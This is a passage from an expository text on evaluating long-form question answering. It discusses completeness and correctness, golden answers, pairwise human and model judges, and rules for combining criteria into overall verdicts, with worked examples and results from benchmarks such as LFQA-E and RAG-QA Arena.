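Completeness is measured as a fraction of what the answer should have contained, and correctness as a fraction of what it did contain. In research on search engines, these kinds of fraction are called recall and precision.

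Suppose a golden answer has eight key points. A system is sure of four of them. It also has six further claims that it is unsure about, of which three are true and happen to be key points. It could write any of these answers:

| Answer | Statements | True | Key points | Completeness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious: only the four sure claims | 4 | 4 | 4 | 50% | 100% |
| Bold: all ten claims | 10 | 7 | 7 | 88% | 70% |
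| Padded: all ten, plus ten true statements that nobody needs | 20 | 17 | 7 | 88% | 85% |

The system can make its answers more complete by guessing, but some guesses will be false. Leaving out whatever it doubts makes the answers more correct but also removes some true points. An answer of one safe sentence would score 100% for correctness, so correctness alone is a poor guide to quality. Dejl and colleagues point out that early automatic methods for checking long answers had this weakness because they measured precision and neglected recall.

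The padded answer is twice as long as the bold one and no more informative, but its correctness is higher because the extra statements make the three false ones a smaller share of the total. Neither completeness nor correctness penalises padding, so conciseness has to be measured separately. One way is to take the share of statements that help to answer the question, which is 7 of 20, or 35%, for the padded answer. Stelmakh and colleagues had the same problem with their automatic score for ASQA, which measured only recall, so they combined it with ROUGE-L, which penalises unnecessary text.

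Judges who compare two answers don't usually calculate any of this, and the wording of the question may not make clear what to count. The bold and padded answers contain three false statements each. A judge who counts errors will call them equally correct, while one who considers the proportion of statements that are false will prefer the padded answer. An evaluator who wants judges to use a particular method has to specify it in the instructions.

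The counts also depend on how an answer is split into claims and how many points it is required to include. Dejl and colleagues split "George Orwell wrote *Animal Farm* and *1984*" into two claims. If an answer credits Orwell with *Animal Farm* and *Brave New World*, its correctness is 50% with splitting and 0% without it. The number of required points is harder to decide, and Dejl and colleagues consider it practically impossible to settle on a definite set of facts that an answer should include. They criticise the workaround of fixing a number in advance and giving full marks to any answer with at least that many true facts. This doesn't show which facts are missing, and it would reward padding. A golden answer supplies a list of points instead, although somebody still has to decide which points to include.

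Both fractions also weight all items equally, so a false statement about melting sugar counts as much as one about the dose of a medicine. Human judges can allow for the difference in importance, which is an advantage over simple counting, but doing so also leads them to disagree, as with the sherpas.

### Which qualities make an answer useful

Cambazoglu and colleagues tested how these qualities relate to what people want from an answer. Twelve participants each wrote 28 questions, 24 of which needed more than a simple fact. Many of the questions came from their own search histories. Each question received one answer from another participant and one from Google. Participants then rated how useful each answer to their own questions was and how far they agreed with 12 statements about it.

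The table gives the correlation between usefulness and eight of the 12 qualities, for the questions that needed more than a fact.

| Quality | What the statement claimed about the answer | Correlation with usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | It is about the subject of the question | 0.65 |
| Completeness | It covers every aspect of the question | 0.65 |
| Comprehensiveness | It is detailed | 0.63 |
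| Correctness | It responds accurately to the question | 0.60 |
| Coherence | It doesn't contradict itself | 0.51 |
| Factuality | It is based on things known to be true | 0.47 |
| Readability | It is fluently written | 0.37 |
| Brevity | It has nothing redundant | 0.37 |

The first four are too close to rank, but they are clearly ahead of readability and brevity. Answers that people found useless were more often incomplete or lacking detail than irrelevant or wrong. For simple factual questions, the correlation for comprehensiveness fell to 0.28, which suggests that people value depth only when the question needs it.

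There are three reasons to treat these numbers with caution. Participants rated answers to their own questions, so they may not have known whether an answer was correct. "Correct" here means that it seemed correct to the person who asked. The same person also gave an answer all its ratings, so a good opinion of one quality may have raised the ratings for the others. Finally, the answers were short by current standards. Those that people found useful averaged about 250 characters, or two or three sentences.

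Completeness and correctness had a correlation of 0.65. The answers in this study came from different writers, and someone who knows a subject well can write an answer that is both more complete and more correct than a novice's. The trade-off between the two applies to a single writer with a fixed amount of knowledge, who has to decide how much to risk. Even brevity correlated positively with completeness, at 0.50. So if system A beats system B on both completeness and correctness, A's answers probably reflect more knowledge. If each system wins on one, their answers may reflect equal knowledge and differ only in caution.

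### How many questions to ask

The main argument for separate questions is that they make a result easier to diagnose, whereas an overall loss doesn't show what to change. A developer whose system loses on correctness but wins on completeness might make it more cautious, or less cautious if the results were reversed.

Separate questions are also easier to answer consistently. Howcroft and colleagues found 50 cases in which a single question mixed two or more qualities, like "how grammatical and readable is this text?" Answers to such questions tend to vary more, for the same reason that judges differ on the overall impression.

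However, no list of questions covers everything that might matter. Belz and colleagues started with the 2020 list of 71 qualities, which grew to 92 when they revised it and to 111 after they surveyed more recent papers. Yang and colleagues then needed six more. Nearly all the additions from Belz and colleagues' surveys came from automatic measures, and they take this as a sign that the list was already close to complete for human evaluation. But they built it from what researchers had chosen to measure, so it would miss any quality that readers care about but researchers have overlooked.

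Longer lists of qualities also cost more and tire the judges. Each participant in Cambazoglu and colleagues' study had to rate 56 answers on 12 qualities, a total of 672 ratings, and the researchers suggested a short break after each quality. Precise definitions add work too. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a detailed procedure for finding factual errors that produced high agreement between judges but took 20 to 30 minutes and cost about $30 per 300-word text.

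Some of that effort goes into questions that are nearly the same. Of the 66 pairs among Cambazoglu and colleagues' 12 qualities, four had correlations above 0.6. Completeness was in three of them, paired with relevance, comprehensiveness and correctness. An evaluator with little time could reasonably drop comprehensiveness, or include it in the definition of completeness. Dropping correctness would be riskier, since a confident answer full of invented detail can look complete to a judge who doesn't know the subject.

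## What the golden answer does to the judgement

A golden answer lets a judge who doesn't know the subject check whether an answer that looks complete really is. Evaluators show the golden answer to judges as a standard, break it into key points for judges to tick off, or enter it as one of the two answers in the pair. The choice affects what a verdict means. For example, an answer can beat the golden answer when the two are compared as a pair, but can at best match it when the golden answer is the standard.

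### Checking an answer against a standard

In the simplest version, judges read the golden answer and decide whether another answer agrees with it. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the researchers judged GPT-4o's answers to questions about legislation this way. They had the official answer to each question and the relevant legal texts, so they didn't need legal expertise. Their verdicts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.88, but the task was fairly easy because they judged one answer at a time and only as correct or incorrect.

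An answer that only partly matches the golden answer is harder to judge. For *Climate Finance Bench* (2025), annotators labelled an answer "correct" if it matched the golden answer, "incomplete" if it was on the right track but missed key details, and "incorrect" if it was factually wrong or off-topic. This scale mixes completeness with correctness and has no good label for an answer that includes every key detail but gets one wrong.

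When Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded the same 330 answers, it matched the human labels 69% of the time, or 84% if "correct" and "incomplete" counted as the same label. So much of the disagreement was probably about whether an answer had left out something important. The automatic judge in *Beyond Case Law* was stricter than people. It rejected an answer that people had accepted in 10.8% of cases, and accepted one that they had rejected in 0.9%. It could reject an answer that was true but not specific enough. If correctness and completeness were separate questions, a judge could call such an answer correct but incomplete.

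### Ticking off key points

Fan and colleagues built *LFQA-E* to test automatic judges, but they also describe in detail how people can compare long answers point by point. The abstracts of the preprint and the 2026 conference version both give 1,618 questions and 7,323 comparisons. The conclusion of the conference version gives 1,625 and 7,649, but the smaller totals are probably right because they match the paper's own breakdown by language.

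Most of the comparisons are in English. Their questions came from recent posts on ELI5, with the top-voted reply as the golden answer. The Chinese questions came from college entrance practice papers and postgraduate entrance exams, for which teachers and professors had written the golden answers. Two annotators checked each golden answer, and the researchers discarded it if either found it invalid, for instance because it was a joke, too vague or plainly false. The annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.78.

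Fan and colleagues chose pairs of answers that were hard to choose between. The human answers had similar votes or exam marks, and the model answers came from two systems of similar ability, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B. GPT-4o rewrote the human answers at greater length, with instructions to add no new facts. The researchers checked 100 of the rewritten answers and found an extra key point in one.

Ten annotators who had studied the relevant subjects compared the answers, after reaching 90% consistency on a trial set of 35. For each pair, an annotator would:

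1. List the key points in the golden answer.
2. Look for each key point in both answers, and mark it as present and accurate, present but inaccurate, or missing.
3. Decide whether any additional information is relevant and useful, and separate the true and false parts of sentences that mix them.
4. Compare the answers on how many key points they contain, how accurate these are and how well each answer keeps to the question.
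5. Choose A, B or a tie.

Each comparison took about seven minutes, so having two annotators judge each of the 7,323 pairs took roughly 1,700 hours. Even so, the annotators' kappa was only about 0.65. One likely reason is that the answers were close. Another is that the annotators listed the key points themselves, so two annotators could start from different lists. An evaluator could prevent this by fixing the list in advance.

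Three people with doctorates later judged the pairs by the same procedure. The researchers compared the original annotators' verdicts with those of the three judges and of automatic judges.

| Judge | Matches in English | Matches in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| People with doctorates | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Auto-J, a small model trained to evaluate answers | 66.8% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5 | 64.8% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 61.7% | 53.2% |
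| ROUGE | 55.5% | 49.7% |
| Choosing by length | 42.8% | 52.6% |

GPT-5, from 2025, was the newest model in the test, so current models may do better. Some of the gap between people and models may also come from their different instructions. People followed the five steps, while the general-purpose language models had to write a brief analysis and pick the answer "closer to the reference answer in terms of content".

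The language models' most common errors were failing to identify key points and failing to mark down irrelevant or false details. For a question about why swear words exist, part of the golden answer was that English speakers came to regard the upper classes' Romance-derived words as refined and the lower classes' Germanic words as crude. One of the two answers made much the same point, using the example of "pig" for the people who raised the animal and "pork" for those who ate it. GPT-4o treated this discussion of class as a departure from the golden answer and chose the other candidate.

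Judges who work through key points don't seem to reward length for its own sake. When Fan and colleagues left out ties, choosing the longer answer matched the human verdict in only 43% of the English comparisons and 57% of the Chinese ones. But nobody judged the same pairs without a golden answer, so it isn't clear whether the procedure explains this result.

### Whether an error counts once or twice

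One *LFQA-E* question asks for the types of white blood cell and their percentages. Its golden answer has five key points. Suppose two systems answer the question like this:

| Key point in the golden answer | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrophils, 50–70% | Correct | Correct |
| Lymphocytes, 20–40% | Correct | Correct |
| Monocytes, 3–8% | Wrong: gives 10–20% | Missing |
| Eosinophils, 0.5–5% | Wrong: gives 10–15% | Missing |
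| Basophils, 0–1% | Correct | Correct |

B is more correct because all three of its statements are true, while three of A's five are. Which answer is more complete depends on the rule for counting key points.

| Rule for completeness | Answer A | Answer B | More complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every key point the answer addresses | 5/5 | 3/5 | A |
| Count only the key points it gets right | 3/5 | 3/5 | Tie |

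If addressing a point counts toward completeness even when the answer gets it wrong, A's errors lower only its correctness and B's omissions lower only its completeness. A then wins on completeness and B on correctness, so the overall verdict depends on which criterion the judge cares about more.

If only correct points count towards completeness, A's errors lower both its completeness and its correctness, while B's omissions lower only its completeness. B then ties with A on completeness and wins on correctness, so there is little reason to prefer A.

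Counting every addressed point keeps completeness separate from correctness, so a developer can see that A covered the whole subject but got two figures wrong. But it also lets a system appear complete by guessing, since any percentage for monocytes would count. Counting only correct points prevents this and better reflects what readers gain, because a false figure doesn't tell them how common monocytes are. Either rule is defensible, but judges need to know which one to use.

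Under the *LFQA-E* guidelines, an annotator could defend choosing either answer. Annotators record inaccurate points separately from missing ones, but then choose the answer that contains more key information "and/or" presents it more accurately. A contains more, while B is more accurate. On the three-label scale in *Climate Finance Bench*, A would probably be labelled "incorrect" and B "incomplete", which puts B ahead.

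The result also depends on what counts as one key point. If the judge counts each cell type and each percentage separately, the golden answer has ten points. A correctly names all five types and gives three correct percentages, so it gets 8/10. B gets 6/10. A is now more complete even if only correct points count, because it gets credit for naming monocytes and eosinophils despite getting their percentages wrong. A is still less correct, because eight of its ten statements are true, while all six of B's are.

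Now suppose B also mentions that lymphocytes come in three main kinds. This is true and relevant, but it isn't in the golden answer. With the original five key points, a judge has several options:

- Ignore the statement. B stays at 3/5 for completeness and 3/3 for correctness, with no credit for the extra information.
- Treat anything absent from the golden answer as an error. B's correctness falls to 3/4, so it does worse for having said something true.
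- Check the statement elsewhere. B's correctness is then 4/4, but its completeness is still 3/5 because the list of key points hasn't changed.

To give B full credit, someone has to add the missing point to the list, which makes six key points. B gets four of them right and A gets three. If only correct points count, B is now more complete, so omitting one point from the golden answer had turned B's win into a tie.

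### The golden answer as a competitor

In *RAG-QA Arena*, Han and colleagues had judges compare the golden answer with a system's answer. The two appeared in random order, and judges did not see the documents behind either one. They did not have to treat the golden answer as right, and they could prefer the system's answer if it was more accurate or more helpful.

For six of the seven subject areas, annotators wrote each golden answer by combining short extracts from an earlier dataset into a coherent paragraph. The earlier dataset's annotators had copied these extracts from relevant documents, such as web pages and forum posts. The new annotators had to include every extract for a question and could add other useful information from the documents. Reviewers checked a tenth of each batch and returned the batch if fewer than 90% of the checked answers were valid. The biomedical answers came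 ready-made from another dataset.

The judges' main criterion was truthfulness, so the answer with less false information won. They chose the one with more true or helpful information only if everything in both answers was true. Under these rules, the incomplete answer about white blood cells beats the one with two false percentages if the judge notices the errors, but a judge with no standard to consult may well miss them. The instructions also told judges to treat a claim as untrue if they couldn't easily tell whether it was true, which puts unfamiliar facts at a disadvantage.

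Three people judged each pair for 700 questions, and the majority verdict counted. If there was no majority, the result was a tie.

| Opponent | Golden answer preferred | Opponent preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original extracts, simply listed | 83.9% | 6.1% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 65.0% | 24.0% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4 | 59.1% | 29.9% | 11.0% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 54.4% | 31.7% | 13.9% |

In another comparison, judges preferred GPT-4's answers over the listed extracts by 78% to 14%. Yet GPT-4 clearly lost to the golden answers, although the annotators had built most of the golden answers from those extracts. Some of the difference between the two results may come from information the annotators added, but much of it is probably due to the writing. When a golden answer is one of the two answers being compared, both its style and its content affect the result.

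The annotators who wrote the golden answers also had an advantage over the systems. They saw all the relevant documents, with the useful phrases highlighted, while each system had only five passages of up to 100 words, chosen by a search program. For about 16% of the full set of questions, GPT-4 replied that it couldn't find an answer, which would explain a good part of its losses. With GPT-4 as the judge, GPT-4o won 36.9% of comparisons when it had five passages and 41.3% when it had ten. A loss to the golden answer can therefore mean that the search failed rather than that the system wrote a poor answer from good passages.

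Han and colleagues considered showing judges the golden answer as a standard, but decided against it because they would have had to compare every pair of systems. With 11 systems, that is 55 comparisons per question, instead of 11 when each system is compared with the golden answer. They could also have shown the golden answer and compared every system with one fixed rival. Comparing systems directly with the golden answer doesn't seem to have distorted their ranking. The order stayed the same when they added comparisons between all the systems on 1,400 questions, again judged by GPT-4. But the combined ranking still included all the comparisons with golden answers, so it wasn't an independent check.

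Comparing systems with golden answers works best when those answers are hard to beat, and human-written answers sometimes aren't. In 2021, WebGPT's best model won 56% of its comparisons with human-written answers. If one system beats the golden answers 96% of the time and another 97%, the results are little evidence of which is better.

### Errors in the golden answer

Golden answers can be wrong, even in widely used datasets. In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) removed 590 of 3,610 questions from one short-answer dataset and 62 of 2,000 from another because the right answer changes over time or the golden answer was unusable. For the question "what season does bart bass die in gossip girl?", the golden answer was a single opening bracket.

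The study did not remove golden answers for being false. For example, the golden answer to whether *Star Wars* was a book or a film first is "film", but the novel came out in 1976, the year before the film. Under the guidelines, annotators had to judge answers according to the golden answer, so they would have to mark "book" as wrong. "Correct" in this study therefore means "in agreement with the golden answer", which is closer to faithfulness than to truth. The annotators agreed closely, with kappas from 0.86 to 1, which shows that they applied this standard consistently but not that the golden answers were true.

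Errors are harder to spot in long golden answers, which contain more claims. The *LFQA-E* guidelines for checking these answers include an example of a good answer, which contains the claim that yawning cools the brain and "brings in oxygen". Experiments have failed to support the old oxygen theory. If it got into the guidelines, annotators could easily miss similar claims.

Fan and colleagues also describe their golden answers as covering all the key points. But under the guidelines, annotators checked only whether an answer was direct, meaningful, factually reasonable and understandable on its own, "even if simplified", so an answer could pass and still omit something important. The golden answers in *RAG-QA Arena* had gaps too, although completeness was part of the review. Of the 100 that reviewers examined, about 91% included everything from the original extracts, compared with 75% of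 the answers GPT-4 wrote for the same task.

Those reviewers checked whether the golden answers matched the documents, not whether they were true. One question was whether readers would understand the word "schadenfreude" in an English text. According to the golden answer, most English-speaking adults wouldn't recognise it. The evidence is a handful of opinions and anecdotes, which the annotator may have summarised faithfully without knowing whether they were right.

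Under the *LFQA-E* guidelines, annotators must "stick to the reference" and set aside their own views of the subject. This makes verdicts more consistent, but it also stops experts who notice an error in the golden answer from correcting it. It would be better for judges to flag doubtful golden answers so that the evaluator can repair them or drop the question. Wang and colleagues did this for unusable golden answers.

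### Good answers that differ from the golden answer

A golden answer can be entirely true and still be only one of many good answers. This matters more for a question like "How does law enforcement track down a criminal during a manhunt?" than for one about white blood cells, where most textbooks would list the same five types. The golden answer to the manhunt question in *LFQA-E* is a personal account from Reddit with four suggestions: look for people the suspect relies on, put the story on local television, use licence-plate scanners and traffic cameras, and set traps on social media.

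Here is how the two answers under comparison overlap with it:

| | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| In the golden answer | Appeals to the public, cameras | Friends and family, social media |
| Not in the golden answer | Phone location, tracking dogs | Phone location, roadblocks, card payments |

The two answers contain about the same number of key points, and the rest of each answer is also sensible. A different police officer might have put tracking dogs first and left out social media. If that officer's account had been the golden answer, the first answer might have won easily.

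GPT-4o chose the first answer because it resembled the golden answer more closely, and Fan and colleagues count this as an error. GPT-4o also treated the card payments as a fault in the second answer because they were supposedly described as ineffective in the golden answer, which doesn't mention them.

The *LFQA-E* guidelines partly allow for this problem by asking annotators whether extra information is relevant and useful, but the final choice still depends on the key points. An evaluator could reduce the problem by combining several good answers into one list, as Han and colleagues did with their documents. Around 65% of their golden answers draw on two or more documents. A longer list lets more good answers score, but no single answer is likely to cover all of it.

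Judges may also favour an answer whose wording resembles the golden answer, even if another answer makes the same points in different words. Researchers in machine translation have disagreed about how strong this effect is. In 2016, Marina Fomicheva and Lucia Specia reported that people's assessments of a translation depended heavily on which human translation they were given as a reference. Qingsong Ma and colleagues replied in 2017 that the analysis had errors, and they found no significant evidence of the bias in their own experiment.

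The wording of a reference could influence judges more when they compare long answers than when they compare translations. Good translations of a sentence differ only in wording, but good explanations may also differ in content, and a judge who is tired or unsure of the subject may rely on phrases they recognise from the golden answer. Listing the key points in plain words before reading the answers should help, because the judge then looks for those points rather than the golden answer's sentences.

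### Whether a golden answer makes judgements more accurate

The agreement figures from Fan and colleagues and *Beyond Case Law* don't show how much the golden answer contributed. The obvious test, which neither study ran, would be to have people judge the same answers with and without a golden answer and compare both sets of verdicts with those of experts.

The evidence is better for automatic judges. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) found that a model's ability to grade answers to a question was closely connected to its ability to answer the question itself. A model could agree well with people on average and still grade badly on the questions it couldn't answer. This is a serious weakness because a judge most needs to catch mistakes on those questions.

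The remedy was to give the judge a correct answer written by a person, and the quality of this answer mattered a great deal. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed with human annotators more when given high-quality golden answers than the much stronger GPT-4o did when given golden answers written by a model. An evaluator with a limited budget may therefore do better to spend it on the golden answers than on a more capable judge.

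Detailed criteria can help in a similar way. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of long financial tasks, a model's scores correlated with those of human experts at only 0.20 without such criteria and at 0.63 with them. Someone without financial expertise had written the scoring prompt, so the criteria may have supplied knowledge that both the prompt and the model lacked.

People probably benefit for the same reason. A judge who doesn't know what proportion of white blood cells are monocytes has no reason to question 10–20%, but can see the error at once by comparing it with the golden answer. The benefit should be smaller for experts.

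A golden answer helps only if the judge uses it. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to grade an answer that named Bidhan Chandra Roy as the first chief minister of West Bengal. The golden answer was Prafulla Chandra Ghosh, but GPT-3.5 accepted Roy, possibly because it relied on its training. People can make the same mistake if they already believe the wrong answer, which is a reason to have them mark each key point before they give a verdict.

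## How the separate judgements add up to an overall one

If judges have compared two answers for completeness, correctness and fluency, an evaluator can easily calculate an overall verdict without asking for one when the same answer wins on everything. But the criteria often conflict. For *SurveyLens* (2026), experts compared literature surveys written by AI systems. Their verdicts on content and outline favoured the same system in 69.4% of cases, and their verdicts on content and references in only 55.6%. To calculate an overall verdict when the criteria conflict, the evaluator needs a rule for weighing one quality against another.

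### Three possible rules

In the earlier example about stale biscuits and bread, Answer A, which leaves out the bread, is 50% complete and 100% correct. Answer B, which adds a false claim about sugar, is 100% complete and 67% correct, because two of its three statements are true.

The simplest rule is a weighted sum:

overall = completeness + w × correctness

The weight w is how much correctness matters relative to completeness. If w is 1, A scores 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 and B scores 1 + 0.67 = 1.67, so B wins. If w is 2, A wins 2.5 to 2.33. A wins whenever w is above 1.5, and B wins whenever it is below. Under this rule, an answer can make up for a weakness in one quality with enough strength in the other.

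Under a threshold rule, an answer with a serious error loses, however good the rest of it is. The other qualities count only if neither answer has such an error. To apply this rule, the evaluator has to define "serious".

Under a strict order of priority, judges compare the answers on the most important criterion and look at the next one only if the first is a tie. If correctness comes first, A wins even though B's error is trivial.

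The rules differ most clearly if B's error changes from a harmless one to a dangerous one:

| Rule | B claims that sugar melts at room temperature | B claims that mouldy bread is safe to eat |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum with equal weights | B wins | B wins |
| Threshold for serious errors, then completeness | B wins | A wins |
| Strict priority, with correctness first | A wins | A wins |

The weighted sum treats both errors alike because each is one false statement out of three. A judge who rated correctness by the harm an error could do would get a different sum. Strict priority also has a practical problem. Two long answers are rarely equally correct, so judges who measure correctness finely will hardly ever reach the second criterion.

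Evaluators sometimes tell judges how to combine the criteria, or set the weights themselves. Han and colleagues told judges to consider helpfulness only if both answers were entirely true, which comes close to giving truth strict priority. For *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of AI systems on investment banking tasks, senior bankers wanted technical correctness to count far more than presentation. As the researchers intended, the resulting weighted scores matched other bankers' side-by-side verdicts on accuracy much better than their verdicts on formatting. Weights chosen this way don't show how people would combine the criteria if left to themselves. To learn that, researchers have to collect both separate and overall judgements and look for a rule that connects them.

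### Fitting a weighted sum to people's ratings

Kamoda, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Influence of Evaluation Aspects on Long-Form Response Assessment*, did this for 300 questions from ELI5. Each question had four answers: the one with the most votes on Reddit, another Reddit answer chosen at random, and a formal and a casual answer from ChatGPT. Three crowdworkers rated each of the 1,200 answers, with ten web pages on hand for checking facts. They gave four ratings:

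- Acceptability, the overall rating, from 0 to 3.
- Factuality, from 0 (not accurate) to 3 (accurate).
- Amount of information: −1 for too little, 0 for enough and 1 for too much.
- Formality: −1 for too casual, 0 for suitable and 1 for too formal.

More isn't always better on the last two scales, so the researchers converted the three separate ratings into distances from the ideal. They then used 80% of the data to find the weights that best predicted acceptability. The result amounts to this formula, in which the vertical bars mean that a minus sign is ignored:

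acceptability = 3 − 2.05 × (3 − factuality)/3 − 0.74 × |amount of information| − 0.34 × |formality|

(The formula printed in the paper swaps factuality and formality, apparently by mistake.)

One of the questions was why people hate the sound of their own recorded voice. The randomly chosen Reddit answer had average ratings of 1.7 for factuality, −1.0 for amount of information and −0.7 for formality. The formula predicts an acceptability of 3 − 0.89 − 0.74 − 0.24 = 1.1, and the workers rated it 1.0 on average.

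On the remaining 20% of the data, the predictions had a correlation of 0.853 with the workers' acceptability ratings. The three criteria therefore account for about 73% of the variation in those ratings (0.853 squared).

Kamoda and colleagues also fitted a decision tree, which makes predictions using a series of cut-offs, such as factuality above 2.5. A tree can represent a threshold or an order of priority, which a weighted sum can't. Its correlation was 0.83, no better than the weighted sum's.

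The counts in the tree look a bit like thresholds, but the weighted sum would produce much the same pattern. When workers gave an answer 0 for factuality, 84% of them also gave it 0 for acceptability, and 2% gave it the top mark. Among answers with full marks for factuality, about 71% also got full marks for acceptability if they had enough information, compared with 5% if they had too little. Under the weighted sum, an answer with 0 for factuality can score at most about 1, and an accurate answer with too little information can score at most 2.3. To tell the rules apart, researchers would need more answers like the one about mouldy bread, which is good except for one dangerous mistake.

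### What the weights do and don't mean

The weight for factuality (2.05) is 2.8 times the weight for amount of information (0.74), but the factuality weight covers three steps, from the best rating to the worst, while the other covers only the step from "enough" to "too little". Each step down in factuality lowers acceptability by 2.05 / 3 = 0.68 points, so dropping from "accurate" to the next rating lowers it slightly less than leaving out too much information does.

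Weights and correlations also depend on which answers people rate. A quality can't explain why people prefer some answers to others if all the answers have it. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), a collection of rated chatbot answers, the correlation between coherence and overall helpfulness was 0.50, down from 0.63 in an earlier collection. The correlation for correctness rose from 0.85 to 0.94. Stronger models had written the newer answers, and most were coherent, so annotators may have cared about coherence as much as before but had fewer incoherent answers to mark down.

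A more serious problem is that the same worker gave all four ratings to an answer. Someone who liked an answer may have rated its factuality generously without checking it, an example of the halo effect. One possible sign of this is that workers agreed less about factuality (Krippendorff's alpha 0.31) than about acceptability (0.48). The difficulty of checking facts may be the whole explanation, but some workers may also have inferred accuracy from their general impression. A stricter test would predict one worker's overall rating from another worker's ratings of the criteria.

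The weights can also reflect qualities that nobody rated. Kamoda and colleagues read 50 of the workers' written reasons for their preferences and found that many mentioned how easy an answer was to understand. If answers that are easy to understand also tend to have the right amount of information, some of the 0.74 is due to ease of understanding.

The exact weights may not matter much. The psychologist Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, examined predictions from weighted sums whose weights were not fitted to the data. A formula with equal weights is likely to predict new cases about as well as one with the best weights for the original data, according to a summary by Daniel Kahneman quoted in Cook (2013), *Robustness of equal weights*.

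*SpeechCritic* (2026) found the same in side-by-side comparisons of speech. Judges chose the better of two recordings on five criteria and overall. A model that could weight the criteria differently predicted 92.1% of the overall verdicts, no better than adding up the five with equal weights. The researchers left out pairs without a majority for the overall verdict, which probably made prediction easier. They warn that the result doesn't show that their list was complete or that judges add up the criteria.

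Equal weights work well because good answers tend to be good in several ways, and almost any set of weights will put such an answer first. The weights matter for pairs like A and B, where each answer is better in some way.

### Predicting choices from independent scores

The nine-feature formula in *LFQA-HP-1M* avoids the problem of one person giving all the ratings. Jahan and colleagues used programs to score the answers' qualities and compared the scores with choices people had already made. For each pair of answers, the formula multiplies the difference in each quality score by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that people preferred the first answer.

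The researchers fitted the weights to a sample of about 5,000 pairs, keeping some back for testing:

| Quality | Weight |
|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.59 |
| Completeness | 0.41 |
| Conciseness | 0.17 |
| Use of examples | 0.12 |
| Fluency | 0.09 |
| Factuality | 0.05 |
| Specificity | 0.04 |
| Grammar | −0.04 |
| Relevance | −0.31 |

Factuality has almost no weight here, though it had by far the largest weight for Kamoda and colleagues. One possible reason is that about 70% of the choices in the sample came from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, where readers can vote without checking anything, while Kamoda and colleagues' workers had web pages to consult and had to rate factuality explicitly. Another is that the program that scored factuality makes mistakes, and a noisy score gets a smaller weight than an accurate one would. The small weight therefore doesn't show that readers are indifferent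 to the truth, since they may not have noticed the errors.

The negative weight for relevance means that the overall judgement tends to fall in the rare case where relevance rises and the other eight scores stay the same. It doesn't show that people prefer irrelevant answers. Jahan and colleagues suggest that long-winded answers may have scored highly for relevance without being popular.

The formula's accuracy of 68% is close to GPT-4o's and impressive for a sum of nine numbers, though guessing would get 50%. The gap between this and the 92% in *SpeechCritic* is probably due partly to where the scores came from. A judge's overall verdict is much easier to predict from the same judge's verdicts on the criteria than from someone else's measurements, which contain different mistakes and don't reflect what the judge noticed.

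### Overall preference and single criteria in research reports

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, by Hwang, Naik and colleagues, tests a weighted sum against experts who judged both ways. The sum came from an automatic benchmark for long research reports on computer science. A language model gives each report four scores, and the benchmark averages them with equal weights:

- Answer recall is the share of required points that the report covers, so it measures completeness.
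- Answer relevance is the share of paragraphs that address the question.
- Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claims they accompany.
- Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support.

In the main test, five experts ranked three reports at a time by overall preference. They covered 200 randomly assigned questions, which gave 600 pairs, and two experts judged each pair. The average of the four automatic scores matched the experts' preferences in 51.6% of pairs, not far below the 55.0% in which the experts agreed with each other. Each score alone matched less often: 47.3% for answer recall, 42.3% for citation precision, 41.9% for citation recall and 34.5% for answer relevance.

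If the experts were weighing several qualities, the average should match their overall preferences better than the individual scores do. But these figures don't show whether the recall score measures recall well. If the experts cared mainly about citations, even a perfect measure of recall would match their overall preferences poorly.

Hwang and colleagues therefore ran two smaller tests in which experts judged each criterion before ranking the reports overall. The experts flagged irrelevant passages, rated how fully the report covered what they expected, and checked the citations for five to eight central claims. This increased the time for three reports from about 45 minutes to 90. In one test, four "near-experts" each judged reports on five questions in or near their field, which gave 60 pairs. In the other, all five "deep experts" each wrote five questions about topics they knew intimately,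 which gave 75 pairs.

The table shows how often each automatic score matched the experts' overall preference and how often it matched their judgement of the same criterion. In the last row, the figures under "same criterion" compare the automatic average with the average of each expert's ratings.

| Automatic score | Near-experts: overall | Near-experts: same criterion | Deep experts: overall | Deep experts: same criterion |
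|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer recall | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Answer relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Average of the four | 65.0% | 66.7% | 57.3% | 58.7% |

The recall score looks useless for predicting overall preference but fairly good for measuring recall. An evaluator who had asked only for overall preferences might have discarded it.

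The size of the jump is less certain. Among the near-experts, it is a rise from 15 of 60 pairs (25.0%) to 35 (58.3%). The 25.0% is also surprisingly low, given that the recall score matched overall preferences in 47.3% of the 600 pairs in the main test. So some of the rise is probably luck, though 58.3% is still higher than 47.3%.

Citation precision didn't improve in the same way, perhaps because the experts chose which claims to check and often chose different ones from the language model. Asking about a single criterion doesn't help much if the two judges are looking at different parts of the answer. When 15 other people checked the same claims as the model, agreement rose to 75% for citation precision and 69% for citation recall.

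The experts also differed in what they valued. One expert's overall preferences followed their own ratings of relevance and recall most closely, while another's followed citation recall and relevance. Qualities outside the benchmark, such as organisation and flow, also influenced them to different degrees. A single set of weights may therefore fit the group but no individual expert. For example, if half the experts always choose the more complete report and half always choose the better-cited one, the fitted weights will be about equal, although no expert weights the two equally.

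### Agreement about systems and agreement about answers

A rule can be wrong about many pairs and still be right about which system is better. Suppose people prefer system X to system Y on 70 of 100 questions. A formula also favours X on 70 questions, but not the same 70. Both conclude that X is better. If the formula's choices have nothing to do with people's, the two will match on about 58 questions:

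0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%

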